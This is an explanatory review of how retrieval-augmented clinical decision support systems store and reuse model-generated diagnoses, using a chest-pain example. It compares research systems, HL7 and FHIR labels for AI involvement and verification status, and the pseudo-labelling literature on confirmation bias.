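# Unvalidated model-generated records in retrieval-augmented clinical systems

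## Background: stored cases, retrieval and unvalidated outcomes

Clinical decision support systems are programs that help clinicians diagnose patients or choose treatments. Some now use large language models and search a store of earlier cases or notes before they answer, and some of those also write to the store. An unvalidated record is one in which the system has entered its own diagnosis as the outcome of a case, and nobody has yet compared that diagnosis with a test result, a follow-up visit or an expert's judgement. A validated record is one whose outcome has passed a stated check of this kind. A later search can return either kind, and the prompt doesn't show which is which unless the store labels each record.

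### How stored cases reach an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step places stored documents or cases in a language model's prompt, the text the model works from, before the model answers. This is done partly because a patient's full record is often too long for a single prompt, as Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*. Irrelevant notes also cost time and money even when they fit. The store can also hold journal articles or guidelines. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the usual biomedical system into four parts: the knowledge source, a retriever that searches it, a re-ranking step that reorders the results, and the language model.

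Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*, set out the sequence for a store of past patients, in a research prototype that suggests prescriptions. An encoder, a neural network that converts text into a long list of numbers (a vector), processes the new patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values and notes. The same encoder has already processed every stored case. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the new vector $E_P$ and each stored vector $E_d$:

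$$\cos(E_P, E_d) = \frac{E_P \cdot E_d}{\lVert E_P \rVert \, \lVert E_d \rVert}$$

The value approaches 1 as the two vectors point in more similar directions. A good encoder gives similar meanings similar directions, so "cancer" can match "neoplasm" (an example from He and colleagues), a match that a plain keyword search would miss. The program keeps the *k* highest-scoring cases and writes them into a template with the new patient's details and an instruction. The language model then produces a ranked list of treatments from the completed template.

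In Garza and colleagues' worked example, the new patient is a 65-year-old man with osteoarthritis and chronic back pain. The search retrieves the cases of two men in their sixties with similar complaints, each with a recommendation of 650 mg of acetaminophen every six hours as needed. The model's output repeats that recommendation word for word. The example illustrates how a stored recommendation can become the model's answer, but it is not evidence of how well the system performs. Cosine similarity measures how alike two descriptions are. Neither it nor the design's optional filters (overlapping diagnosis, recency and class of drug) take into account whether the acetaminophen helped either man.

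MedRAG, the system in *A Smart Multimodal Healthcare Copilot with Powerful LLM Reasoning* (2025), retrieves the three most similar health records in the same way. It also generates further questions about the patient until a stored record passes a set similarity threshold. The stored records therefore affect both when the questioning ends and what the answer is.

Retrieved text can lead a model away from a correct diagnosis. In *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a separate classifier first ranked the possible diseases, and a language model then wrote the differential diagnosis with retrieved material in its prompt. The classifier was right in 88 of 96 usable outputs, but the model's text mentioned the true diagnosis in only 69. In the main type of failure, the retrieved text supported another disease, and the model ranked that disease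 above the classifier's correct answer.

Similar text is not always useful, either. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), eighteen medical experts assessed the passages a conventional system retrieved from a mixed medical corpus for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none was. GPT-4o's response-level factuality fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it. In a later test of nine models, rewriting the queries and filtering out irrelevant passages raised every model's average accuracy above its level with conventional retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than they had without retrieval. Neither study added unvalidated records to the store, so both provide evidence only about the mechanism.

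### The case-based reasoning cycle

The practice of reusing old cases is much older than the language model. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s, solves a new problem by finding a similar past one and adapting its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who is reminded of a patient he treated two weeks earlier. They divided the work into four steps, which *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) carries over to language-model agents:

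1. Retrieve the most similar past cases.
2. Reuse their solutions to propose one for the new problem.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, in the real world or by asking a teacher, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

RAG over past patients covers the first two steps, retrieve and reuse. Problems can arise in the other two, revise and retain. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) writes a case as a triple $C = (P, S, R)$ of problem, solution and result. A new case starts as $(P, \phi, \phi)$, where $\phi$ marks an empty place. Reuse fills in $S$. Revise obtains $R$ and corrects $S$ if the result is wrong, and retain then adds the case to the store. If a system skips revise, it stores $(P, S, \phi)$, a case with a solution but no result, and later searches can return it alongside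 complete cases.

Aamodt and Plaza anticipated this problem, noting that evaluation usually happens outside the system and that in medicine the success or failure of a treatment may take from a few hours to several months to appear. They allowed the case to be stored in the meantime, but it "has to be marked as a non-evaluated case".

Recent medical systems handle the revise step in different ways. *TheraAgent* (2026), which predicts how patients will respond to a radioactive cancer treatment, adds a case to memory once the treatment outcome is available. Waiting matters because one of its estimates is the plain average of the outcomes among the *k* most similar past patients. With *k* = 5, a single wrong outcome would move that estimate by 20 percentage points.

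Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, put a clinician in the revise step. Their assistant runs offline on an ordinary laptop, for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Saving finished work is attractive there because one stage of reasoning takes 40 to 60 seconds and the same presentation recurs many times in a season. After each stage, the clinician can save the output as generated, revise it and save it, or store nothing. The first option retains a case without revising it. The assistant does label every retrieved assessment with its date and provenance (who or what produced it), because a clinician could otherwise mistake a repeated assessment for corroborating evidence.

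In other designs, the agent does more to manage the store. SEA, the diagnostic agent in *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (2026), keeps a limited number of recent cases and condenses the ones it evicts into general diagnostic rules. *GSEM* (2026) gives each stored experience a quality score between 0 and 1 and updates its memory from a feedback signal after every task. Such a score is only as reliable as the feedback behind it, which could be a biopsy result or much weaker evidence.

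### The case base and the patient record

All of these systems search a case base, which is a store of past cases from many patients, each with a description and an outcome. The patient record is a separate store that holds the notes, results and codes kept about one person. Roberts and colleagues write about retrieval from the patient record, where a tool searches a patient's own history to summarise a problem, answer a question or draft a note. If a search runs across all patients' records, as in MedRAG, those records serve as a case base.

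A wrong diagnosis in the case base can affect any later patient who resembles the first, while one in the patient record turns up at that same patient's next visit. Roberts and colleagues count a claim as a precision error when the patient's data do not substantiate it, and they describe links back to the source note as the accepted remedy. This safeguard is weaker when the source note is itself an unchecked model output. The link then leads to the mistake, and an answer that repeats it faithfully contains no precision error under their definition.

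Privacy is another difference between the two stores. A stored case in Aletheia records symptoms, duration, an age band and sex, but nothing that identifies the patient, so a lost laptop would disclose little. Without an identifier, however, a later test result cannot be matched to the case it would confirm or refute.

### A running example: chest pain

Suspected heart attack illustrates the timing problem because the evidence arrives in stages. The main blood test measures troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases. A raised level shows injury, and a rise or fall between samples shows that the injury is acute. Hospitals therefore test on arrival and again one to two hours later, and often need a third sample at three hours, according to Mair (2026) in *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department*. A diagnosis of myocardial infarction (heart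 attack) also requires evidence that the muscle was short of blood, from symptoms, the electrocardiogram (ECG), imaging or a clot in a coronary artery (*Contemporary Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*).

Suppose an emergency department uses an assistant that retrieves cases from a shared case base and adds new ones to it. A 58-year-old man arrives with chest pressure and an inconclusive ECG. The assistant retrieves five similar cases, suggests myocardial infarction, and immediately saves his case description with "myocardial infarction" as the outcome, before his first troponin result is back. Twenty minutes later, a woman arrives with a similar complaint, and his case is among the five the assistant retrieves for her.

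A study at a Hamburg hospital suggests how often such an early entry would be wrong. In *Bedside echocardiography in patients with suspected acute myocardial infarction without ST elevation*, Haller, Schock and colleagues (2025) followed 2,779 patients, of whom 366 had an infarction. A standard algorithm using troponin at arrival and at one hour ruled infarction out in 1,203 patients, ruled it in for 497 and left 1,079 undecided. Of the 497 ruled in, 297 had an infarction. Even an assistant that waited for both samples and then stored "infarction" for every ruled-in patient would therefore have created 200 wrong records out of 497. The invented assistant stores its answer earlier, with less information. Diagnosis is harder still in ordinary emergency departments, where, according to Mair, about half of tested patients fall in the undecided zone and 5–10% have an infarction.

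A wrong entry can look convincing, as one of Mair's cases shows. A 50-year-old man who had been resuscitated after a cardiac arrest had a markedly abnormal ECG and rising troponin. Angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries, ruled out significant coronary disease. A brain scan then showed a severe haemorrhage, which had injured the heart through the nervous system. A record saved before those two examinations could have contained the wrong diagnosis even if every laboratory value was correct.

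### Four kinds of stored outcome

The words "myocardial infarction" in an outcome field can rest on very different support.

| Stored outcome | What supports it | In the chest-pain example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by test or follow-up | A later finding that settles the diagnosis | Changing troponin, and a clot seen at angiography | Validated |
| Adjudicated by experts | Reviewers apply a written definition to the whole file | Two cardiologists decide, a month or more later | Validated |
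| Signed off only | A clinician accepted the suggestion | The emergency doctor clicks "accept" before the troponin result | Unvalidated |
| Unchecked model output | The model's answer alone | The entry saved on arrival | Unvalidated |

Expert adjudication is slow and laborious. In the Hamburg study, two cardiologists independently reviewed all the available information at least one month after the patient's visit, and a third settled disagreements. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay*, a study of testing before patients reach hospital, the two adjudicators had 30-day follow-up data and did not see the output of the decision aids under evaluation. A clinician who signs off on a suggestion does see it, and their approval does not by itself show that the suggestion is correct. Aletheia's "clinician-corrected" label has the same limitation. A doctor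 who rewrites an assessment has done more than one who clicks to approve it, but may have done so before any test result came in.

A validated record should also name the definition its checkers used, because definitions change. Haller and colleagues used the Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction, which numbers the types of infarction. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in August that the fifth edition replaces the numbers with primary, secondary and procedure-related infarction. Nedungadi (2026) notes in *Top Things to Know* that the new edition also treats MINOCA (heart-muscle injury without obstructed coronary arteries) as a working diagnosis rather than a final one. A store that files MINOCA as a confirmed outcome would no longer match the definition.

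In machine learning, a pseudo-label is an unchecked model output that later steps treat as true. The term comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few examples with trusted labels and many with none. The theory of semi-supervised learning gives reasons to weight pseudo-labels below trusted ones. The man's "myocardial infarction" is a pseudo-label in this sense until somebody checks it, although the fit is imperfect because a stored case is added to a prompt and doesn't change the model's parameters, as training on a pseudo-label would.

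When the woman arrives, the assistant could handle his record in one of three ways. It could exclude the record from the search until a check is complete, which is how *TheraAgent* treats new cases. That protects her from his possible misdiagnosis, but a store that waits for expert adjudication will lack at least the most recent month of cases, and a small store may contain few useful cases in the meantime (*TheraAgent* started from 35 documented cases). The assistant could instead treat the record like any other, which needs no extra machinery but gives a guess the same weight as a diagnosis that two cardiologists agreed on. Or it could follow the 1994 advice and keep the record available, mark it as unvalidated, and rank it below validated ones. That requires a reliable status on every record, and somebody has to decide how much lower to rank the unvalidated ones.

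## How model-generated outcomes are stored and labelled

A record can be labelled accurately only if someone knows, when it is written, what supports the outcome. Few hospitals have had to deal with this yet. According to *Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare* (2026), a review of 23 clinical systems, almost all deployed systems start each session with nothing retained from earlier patients. The systems that do store cases are mostly research prototypes, and they differ mainly in what they require before storing a case.

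### Waiting for the outcome

*TheraAgent*, which waits for the treatment outcome before it adds a case, has the strictest rule. Its patients have advanced prostate cancer, and their treatment is a radioactive drug that attaches to PSMA, a protein on the cancer cells. Before treatment starts, the system predicts whether PSA, a blood marker of the disease, will fall by at least half within two treatment cycles, and whether the patient will survive for more than 12 months. Each entry in its memory is a pair,

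$$m^{(j)} = (\mathbf{f}^{(j)}, y^{(j)}),$$

where $\mathbf{f}^{(j)}$ is the profile of past patient $j$ and $y^{(j)}$ is what actually happened to him on both counts. The system's own prediction does not go into $y$.

The program retrieves cases by matching features rather than comparing vectors. It indexes entries by PSMA level, spread to the liver or lungs, and earlier chemotherapy, and for a new patient it returns the *k* closest cases with their outcomes. When three or more stored cases share a combination of features, it treats the combination as a pattern and saves the percentage of those cases that had the outcome in question alongside them. With only three cases, this percentage can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. In the paper's example, seven of eight patients with high PSMA and no liver metastases had responded.

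The evidence that this memory helps is weak. In an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, the system made two predictions for each of 35 real patients. It got 53 of the 70 predictions right (75.7%) with the memory and 49 (70.0%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the four extra correct predictions concerned PSA and one concerned survival.

The PSA result takes two treatment cycles and the survival result takes a year. *TheraAgent* gives no rule for a patient who has only the PSA result so far.

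A documented outcome does not show that the rest of the entry is correct. One language model reads the imaging report, one the laboratory values and one the clinical notes, and a fourth merges their work into the profile. If one of them misinterprets the imaging, the system stores the mistake with a correct outcome and matches later patients against the flawed profile. Each of the three readers attaches a confidence score to its work, but the stored pair of profile and outcome has no separate field for that score. The label "validated" can therefore apply only to the outcome field.

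### Leaving the decision to the clinician

Aletheia, the offline assistant, lets the clinician choose what to save without waiting for an outcome, and Walusimbi and colleagues set no default for this choice. In the clinics they describe, one clinical officer may see 80 to 120 patients a day, with less than five minutes for each, so a preselected "save" would probably fill the store with output that nobody had read.

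Walusimbi and colleagues regard a record marked clinician-corrected as "no longer a model output" but an assessment that a clinician has read and accepted. However, the mark shows that a clinician edited the record, which is only a rough guide to whether they read it. If a doctor studies an assessment, agrees with every word and saves it, the stored record looks the same as if they had saved it unread. Changing one minor phrase is enough for the record to receive the stronger clinician-corrected mark.

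The more useful safeguard applies when the program recalls a stored case. It looks for a case with the same symptoms, duration band, age group, sex, stage of assessment and input to that stage. It then replays the stored text word for word, with its date and provenance, and flags entries older than a set age because guidance changes. The clinician can always ask for a fresh answer instead.

Suppose the model misdiagnoses a patient's typhoid as malaria in March, the clinician saves the result, and the program retrieves it for a similar patient in April. The record's date and provenance show that it is the model's output from March, not a second diagnosis of malaria.

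No published figures measure how well this storage and labelling works. Walusimbi and colleagues tested the model without its case base, and it ranked the right diagnosis first in eight of ten cases (95% confidence interval 49 to 94%). The share of wrong answers among records saved as generated could therefore be small or close to half. They also decided not to train the model on its clinicians' corrections for now, because the case base comes from one facility and has had no external audit.

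### Taking the answer from a simulator or an old file

Much of the research on medical agents that learn from stored experience avoids the problem of unvalidated records because the researchers already know the correct answers. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential example, describes a simulated hospital in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. The program gives each simulated patient a disease from a predefined list, and a language model generates matching symptoms, test results and treatment. The doctor agent sees none of this until it asks questions or orders a test.

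After the doctor agent answers, the program compares the answer with the assigned disease and proceeds in one of two ways:

- If the answer is right, the question, the answer and the reasoning go into a library of medical records.
- If the answer is wrong, the agent receives the correct answer, writes a general principle to avoid the mistake, and tries the same question again with that principle in its prompt. The program stores the principle only if the second attempt succeeds.

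The retest is a weak check because the agent writes the principle after seeing the answer. According to one stored principle in the paper's case study, acute nasopharyngitis (a common cold) was incorrect and chronic bronchitis fits the patient better. An agent with that principle in its prompt would pass the retest even if it didn't help with any other patient.

Li and colleagues trained the doctor agent on 10,000 simulated patients with eight respiratory diseases, and its diagnostic accuracy reached 95.6%. They describe the method as needing no manually labelled data. This is true only because the simulator supplies a label with every patient, which does not happen in an emergency department.

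*MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026), a later test environment for doctor agents, splits each case into a patient view, an examination view and a manager view. Only the manager, another language model, has the reference diagnosis, which it uses to score the doctor agent's final answer. It may then write short cards to memory, in the form "IF … THEN" for a success and "IF … AVOID" for a mistake. The doctor agent retrieves the three most relevant cards before later decisions.

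In Zhang's test on 200 new cases, an agent with memory from earlier cases needed 0.915 fewer turns per case than one without. It also scored 0.0483 higher on a utility measure that combines the quality of the answer with the resources used to reach it. Based on the measure's weights, the shorter consultations account for about 0.018 of that gain. The memory kept growing during the test, so the manager's feedback on earlier test cases could explain some of the improvement. Zhang offers this as a controlled way to measure memory, but we can learn little from it about stores whose records nobody checks against known answers.

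Old hospital records are a more realistic source of answers. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, an agent built on 2,400 de-identified cases of acute abdominal pain from a Boston hospital. The possible diagnoses are appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis. The agent requests examinations one at a time, commits to a diagnosis, and then writes a three-part lesson on the pattern of presentation, which tests to order, and how to decide between diagnoses. The program stores each lesson with its place in the sequence, the diagnostic category, and whether the agent got the main diagnosis right.

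DxEvolve keeps the lessons from its failures. Ren and colleagues looked at the cases where the full system succeeded and its baseline failed, and found that lessons from failed episodes made up a larger share of what the agent retrieved in those cases than in the evaluation overall. A wrong case can evidently be useful, provided that the store records that it was wrong. This is harder to do in live use, because the diagnosis field would still be blank for a patient in the emergency department. The patients in this study had left hospital years earlier, and their diagnoses were on file.

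Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* that a medical agent never observes the patient's underlying condition, only indirect evidence such as images, earlier reports and the output of its tools. They call self-improvement in clinical use an aspiration rather than a solved capability.

### Using agreement in place of an answer

*MedZERO* (2026) does without reference answers altogether. It trains two models against each other. The Examiner writes medical questions, each with a set of possible answers and some "triplets", which are short facts in the form subject, relation, object. The Reasoner answers each question nine times without seeing the options, and a separate model then matches each free-text answer to an option. If $n_j$ answers match option $j$, and $n_{\text{valid}}$ answers match any option at all, the agreement score is

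$$s = \max_j \frac{n_j}{n_{\text{valid}}}.$$

The system keeps a question when $s$ is between 0.3 and 0.8, and adds the question's triplets to a permanent store that the Reasoner can search from then on. When all nine answers match an option, this range corresponds to three to seven of them agreeing. If eight or nine agree, the question is too easy to be worth training on, and the system discards it along with its facts.

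The filter therefore selects for difficulty rather than truth. Nine answers from one model can share the same mistake, and the facts that enter the store come from questions on which the model's answers conflicted. The Examiner receives a small reward when retrieved evidence supports the Reasoner's working, but the admission step doesn't test the triplets themselves.

The filter still helped on benchmark questions. Averaged over five scores, accuracy was 33.46% with the 2,599 filtered triplets, 29.83% with all 5,014 candidates and 26.48% with no permanent store. A random selection of the same size as the filtered set gave 22.71%, which is worse than having no permanent store. The quality of the facts alone is hard to accept as the explanation, since the unfiltered set improved accuracy. *MedZERO* acknowledges that incorrect evidence and biased curation can still leave lasting mistakes in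 the store.

One of its rules would suit a clinical case base. While the Examiner is training, the Reasoner cannot retrieve triplets from the current batch, so a question's own triplet is never used as evidence for answering it. In the chest-pain example, the same rule would hide the man's own saved entry when the assistant reassesses him an hour later. Otherwise the assistant would retrieve that entry, with its diagnosis of "myocardial infarction", as if it were a very similar past case.

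The systems compare as follows.

| System | What it stores | When it writes | Where the correctness signal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TheraAgent* | Patient profile and treatment outcome | Once the outcome is available | Blood tests and survival |
| Aletheia (Walusimbi and colleagues) | One stage of an assessment | When the clinician chooses to save | The clinician's judgement that day |
| Agent Hospital (Li and colleagues) | Correct answers, and principles from mistakes | After a correct answer or a passed retest | The disease the simulator assigned |
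| MedEvoEval (Zhang) | Short rules | After the manager has scored the case | A reference diagnosis |
| DxEvolve (Ren and colleagues) | Lessons, each with a right-or-wrong flag | After every case | The diagnosis already in the hospital's files |
| *MedZERO* | General medical facts, not patient cases | When agreement is between 0.3 and 0.8 | The model's agreement with itself |

### The HL7 label for AI involvement

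Records often move between systems, so a status that only the original program can read is of limited use. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, is developing a common label. Its data format, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), divides a patient's record into "resources", such as a laboratory observation, a diagnosis or a care plan, each with named fields. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking resources that AI has produced or altered.

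The guide is still changing. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot*, a blog post from December 2025, announced that HL7's members would soon vote on the guide and that developers would test it in January. The ballot text carried a notice that no official version existed yet. The working text that followed is version 1.0.0, for trial use, but HL7 says that this build is not an authorised publication and is subject to regular change.

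The label is the code AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in the `meta.security` field at the top of every resource, so a program can find it regardless of the resource type. An earlier draft made the label optional, but HL7 now requires it for any resource that AI has influenced, even if the AI supplied only one element. A further marker can identify the elements the AI supplied.

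Details go in a separate Provenance resource that points to the labelled one. Under the guide's AI Provenance profile, it can record the AI system and version, the prompt, the patient data the system received, the time, and the people involved. The Provenance resource is optional, and HL7 warns that AI may have been used even when there isn't one.

Provenance is also the place to record human review. HL7's worked example lists two "agents" behind an observation and a care plan: an AI system as author and a person as verifier. The AIAST code doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the output, so a program that reads only this label cannot distinguish a reviewed diagnosis from an unreviewed one. HL7 noted this gap in the ballot version and proposed experimental codes to add context, but later removed them.

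A verifier entry also doesn't establish that an outcome was validated. It records that a named person looked at the output and signed it off, but it has no required field for the test result, follow-up visit or diagnostic definition needed to validate the outcome. In an older draft, HL7 suggested that a reader might rely on human-verified results "with less scrutiny". That seems reasonable for a summary the clinician can compare with the source notes, but less so for a diagnosis accepted before the first troponin result.

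HL7 has also added a way to record how certain the AI was, but this does not validate the outcome, because the model's certainty can itself be inaccurate. Aletheia has an expected calibration error of 0.275, meaning its stated probabilities differed from the observed accuracy by an average of 27.5 percentage points. A stored "90% likely" from such a model is a record of its output and only weak evidence about the patient.

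### Why AI involvement and validation need separate fields

HL7 wrote its guide to make AI use visible, and states that it does not intend to validate or invalidate the resulting data. A system that treats the AIAST label as a synonym for "unvalidated" will misclassify labelled data that have been validated and unlabelled data that have not, as the chest-pain example shows.

| | Outcome validated | Outcome not validated |
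|---|---|---|
| **AI involved** | The assistant suggests infarction, and angiography later shows a clot | The assistant's entry, saved on arrival |
| **No AI involved** | Two cardiologists adjudicate the case from the full file | The emergency doctor's own first impression, before any troponin result |

In one of HL7's examples, a provider receives a PDF with a patient's HbA1c result, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and an AI system converts it into FHIR resources. All of these resources need the AIAST label, even though the laboratory measured the HbA1c and the AI could only have copied it wrongly. A search that excluded every labelled resource would therefore lose a real test result. The emergency doctor's guess would still be accepted if the search treated every unlabelled resource as reliable.

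FHIR already has a field for the other fact. Its Condition resource, which holds a diagnosis or health problem, includes `verificationStatus`, with six possible values:

- `unconfirmed`: there is not enough evidence to treat the condition as confirmed.
- `provisional`: a tentative diagnosis that is still under consideration.
- `differential`: one of several competing diagnoses.
- `confirmed`: there is enough diagnostic or clinical evidence to treat the condition as present.
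- `refuted`: later evidence has ruled the condition out.
- `entered-in-error`: the entry was a mistake and is not valid.

The man's "myocardial infarction" would be labelled `provisional` on arrival. If the assistant had saved a ranked list instead, each diagnosis on it would be labelled `differential`. The labels are the same whether a doctor or a program suggested the diagnosis.

This field is optional, so a receiving system can't assume that it will have a value. It also belongs to Condition, and an outcome such as a fall in PSA would normally be stored in an Observation, which has no such field. Most importantly, `confirmed` does not show how the diagnosis was checked. One hospital may use it only after angiography, while another lets a doctor select it at sign-off. A case base that draws on both would contain records with the same label that were checked to different standards.

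### A minimal record for the chest-pain case

The schema below separates these facts. The middle column shows what the record should hold when the assistant saves the man's case, before his troponin result is back. The right-hand column shows where each item would go if the case base used FHIR internally, though it doesn't have to.

| Field | Value at the first save | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
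| Case key | A code that the hospital can link to the patient | `Condition.subject` |
| Outcome | Myocardial infarction | `Condition.code` |
| Outcome status | Provisional | `Condition.verificationStatus` |
| Basis for status | Empty; troponin pending | `Condition.evidence` |
| Definition used | Empty | A note or local extension |
| AI involvement | Yes | AIAST in `meta.security` |
| Author | The assistant, with its version | `Provenance.agent`, as author |
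| Sign-off | None | `Provenance.agent`, as verifier |
| Material in the prompt | His description and ECG, and the keys of the five retrieved cases | `Provenance.entity` |
| Time of entry | Date and time | `Condition.recordedDate` |

The case key allows a later laboratory result to be matched to the record, which is not possible with Aletheia's anonymous cases. The empty fields are deliberately left blank to show that a check is outstanding and to give a later reviewer somewhere to record the result.

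The five case keys in the list of retrieved cases show what was in the prompt when the assistant suggested infarction. They are not evidence that the man had one, so they should not appear under the basis for status. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems record their own workings, separates what influenced an output from what supports it: "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing".

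If angiography then shows a clot, the status changes to `confirmed`, the basis lists the angiogram and the troponin results, and the definition field records which edition of the universal definition the reviewers applied. If his troponin stays flat and his doctors rule infarction out, the status changes to `refuted`. The AIAST label stays in both cases because the assistant wrote the original entry. If the emergency doctor clicks "accept" in the meantime, only the sign-off field changes.

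The assistant should have permission to write the outcome, the author and the prompt material, but not to set the status to `confirmed` or fill in the sign-off. Unrestricted write access also lets people or software add deliberately false records. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident logs in the work they surveyed.

These fields help the woman who arrives twenty minutes later only if her prompt includes them. DxEvolve's right-or-wrong flag, for example, is metadata that Ren and colleagues use for analysis and oversight. They do not list it among the parts of a lesson that guide the agent. Whatever rank the search gives the man's case, its entry in her prompt should read something like "myocardial infarction, suggested by the assistant 20 minutes ago, first troponin pending, no clinician review".

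## Why semi-supervised learning gives unvalidated labels less weight

A status field shows which records are unvalidated, but not how much less they should count. Semi-supervised learning has dealt with a similar question since the 1960s, according to *DoubleMatch* (2022). A program supplies many of its own labels, called pseudo-labels, and researchers limit their influence on the result by scaling it or by discarding doubtful labels. Part of this reasoning also applies to a case base, where it leads to a weight for each retrieved record.

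### Self-training

The basic method, self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a model on the examples with trusted labels.
2. Have that model label the remaining examples.
3. Train on both sets together.

Many versions then repeat the last two steps with the new model. Training means adjusting the model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the labels. In self-training the loss usually has a supervised term and a pseudo-label term:

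$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{j=1}^{N_u} \ell\big(f(x_j), \hat{y}_j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for example $x$, $y_i$ is a trusted label, $\hat{y}_j$ is a pseudo-label, and $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from its label. With $\lambda = 0$, the pseudo-labels have no influence. With $\lambda = 1$, the two sets have equal influence, so if there are ten times as many pseudo-labels as trusted labels, each pseudo-label has a tenth of the influence of a trusted one.

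Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) explain in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that without this balance, when a program just adds up the loss over every example, the larger set dominates. In one of their set-ups, only 500 images had trusted labels, and a typical batch of 100 training images contained just one of them. Most of the training consisted of learning to reproduce the model's own guesses.

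In 2013, Lee, in *Pseudo-Label*, proposed taking the model's most probable class for each unlabelled example and treating it as true. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) gives this as the first use of pseudo-labels in deep learning for images. A model's guesses are at their worst early in training, so Lee's method starts with a weight of zero and raises it gradually:

$$\lambda(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \lambda_{\max}\,\dfrac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1} & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \lambda_{\max} & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

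In this schedule $t$ is the amount of training so far, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ mark the start and end of the increase.

*FixMatch* (2020) added a confidence threshold. The method makes a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of each unlabelled image. The model predicts a label for the lightly altered copy and, if its confidence exceeds a preset level, is trained to give the heavily altered copy the same label. In effect, each pseudo-label gets a weight of either 1 or 0.

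A single confidence threshold works badly when some classes are rare. In *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning*, Lovitt, Ma and colleagues (2024) sorted Reddit posts into four risk levels and found that almost all the predictions above a threshold came from the most common level. Each round of self-training then added more posts from that level, and performance fell. They instead took the most confident 25% of predictions within each level. A case base that accepted only confident diagnoses could likewise fill up with common conditions.

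### Confirmation bias

Suppose a model gives an unlabelled patient a 70% probability of infarction. The pseudo-label records only "infarction", and training on it pushes the model's probability above 70% without any new evidence about the patient. If the patient had some other condition, training has made the model more confident in a wrong prediction. Arazo and colleagues call this confirmation bias and point out that a model in this state also tends to resist later change.

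They measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 4,000 trusted labels, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a model less confident, reduced that to 7.2%. With only 500 trusted labels, the error rate with blending alone was 32.1%, so they also set a minimum number of trusted examples for every batch. This has the same purpose as a larger weight on the supervised term, because it ensures that the model trains on correct labels throughout.

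With both changes, pseudo-labelling matched or beat the more complicated methods of the time, so Arazo and colleagues' work is evidence that pseudo-labels are useful as well as risky.

Confirmation bias has a narrower meaning in semi-supervised learning than in psychology. It describes a model that becomes more confident in its own output by training on it. In a retrieval system, any such growth in confidence has to come through the stored records rather than through training.

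### Over-confident labels in breast pathology

A confidence threshold only helps if the model's confidence indicates how likely its labels are to be correct. In *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators* (August 2026), Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues trained models to recognise tumour in small square images cut from microscope slides. One model gave each unlabelled image a probability of showing tumour, and the program kept the image if that probability was at least 85% or at most 15%. A separate model then trained on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images.

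The final classifiers were over-confident. Of the images they rated 65% likely to show tumour, only about 53% did. Zhaksylyk and colleagues conclude that the pseudo-labels were noisier than the 85% threshold implied, which would mean that fewer than 85% of the kept labels were right. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they checked the calibration of the final classifiers and not of the models that supplied the labels.

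Raising the threshold to 95% did not solve the problem. The program kept fewer than half of the unlabelled images, and AUC fell slightly, from 0.847 to 0.831, in the basic version of the method. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random tumour image above a random image without tumour. Zhaksylyk and colleagues recommend calibrating the labelling model before filtering, but they did not try this.

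Of the three models trained only on expert labels, the most accurate (AUC 0.863) produced the worst pseudo-labels. One classifier trained with those pseudo-labels reached an AUC of only 0.746. These figures are imprecise because there were only 60 test patients, but they suggest that a model's general accuracy is a poor substitute for checking the labels it stores.

The pseudo-labels brought no clear benefit in this study. The best classifiers that used them scored 0.847 and 0.860, just below the 0.863 of the best model without them. Zhaksylyk and colleagues describe the 0.847 as close to the supervised result with far fewer expert labels, but they report that the final classifiers also trained on all 276,267 labelled images.

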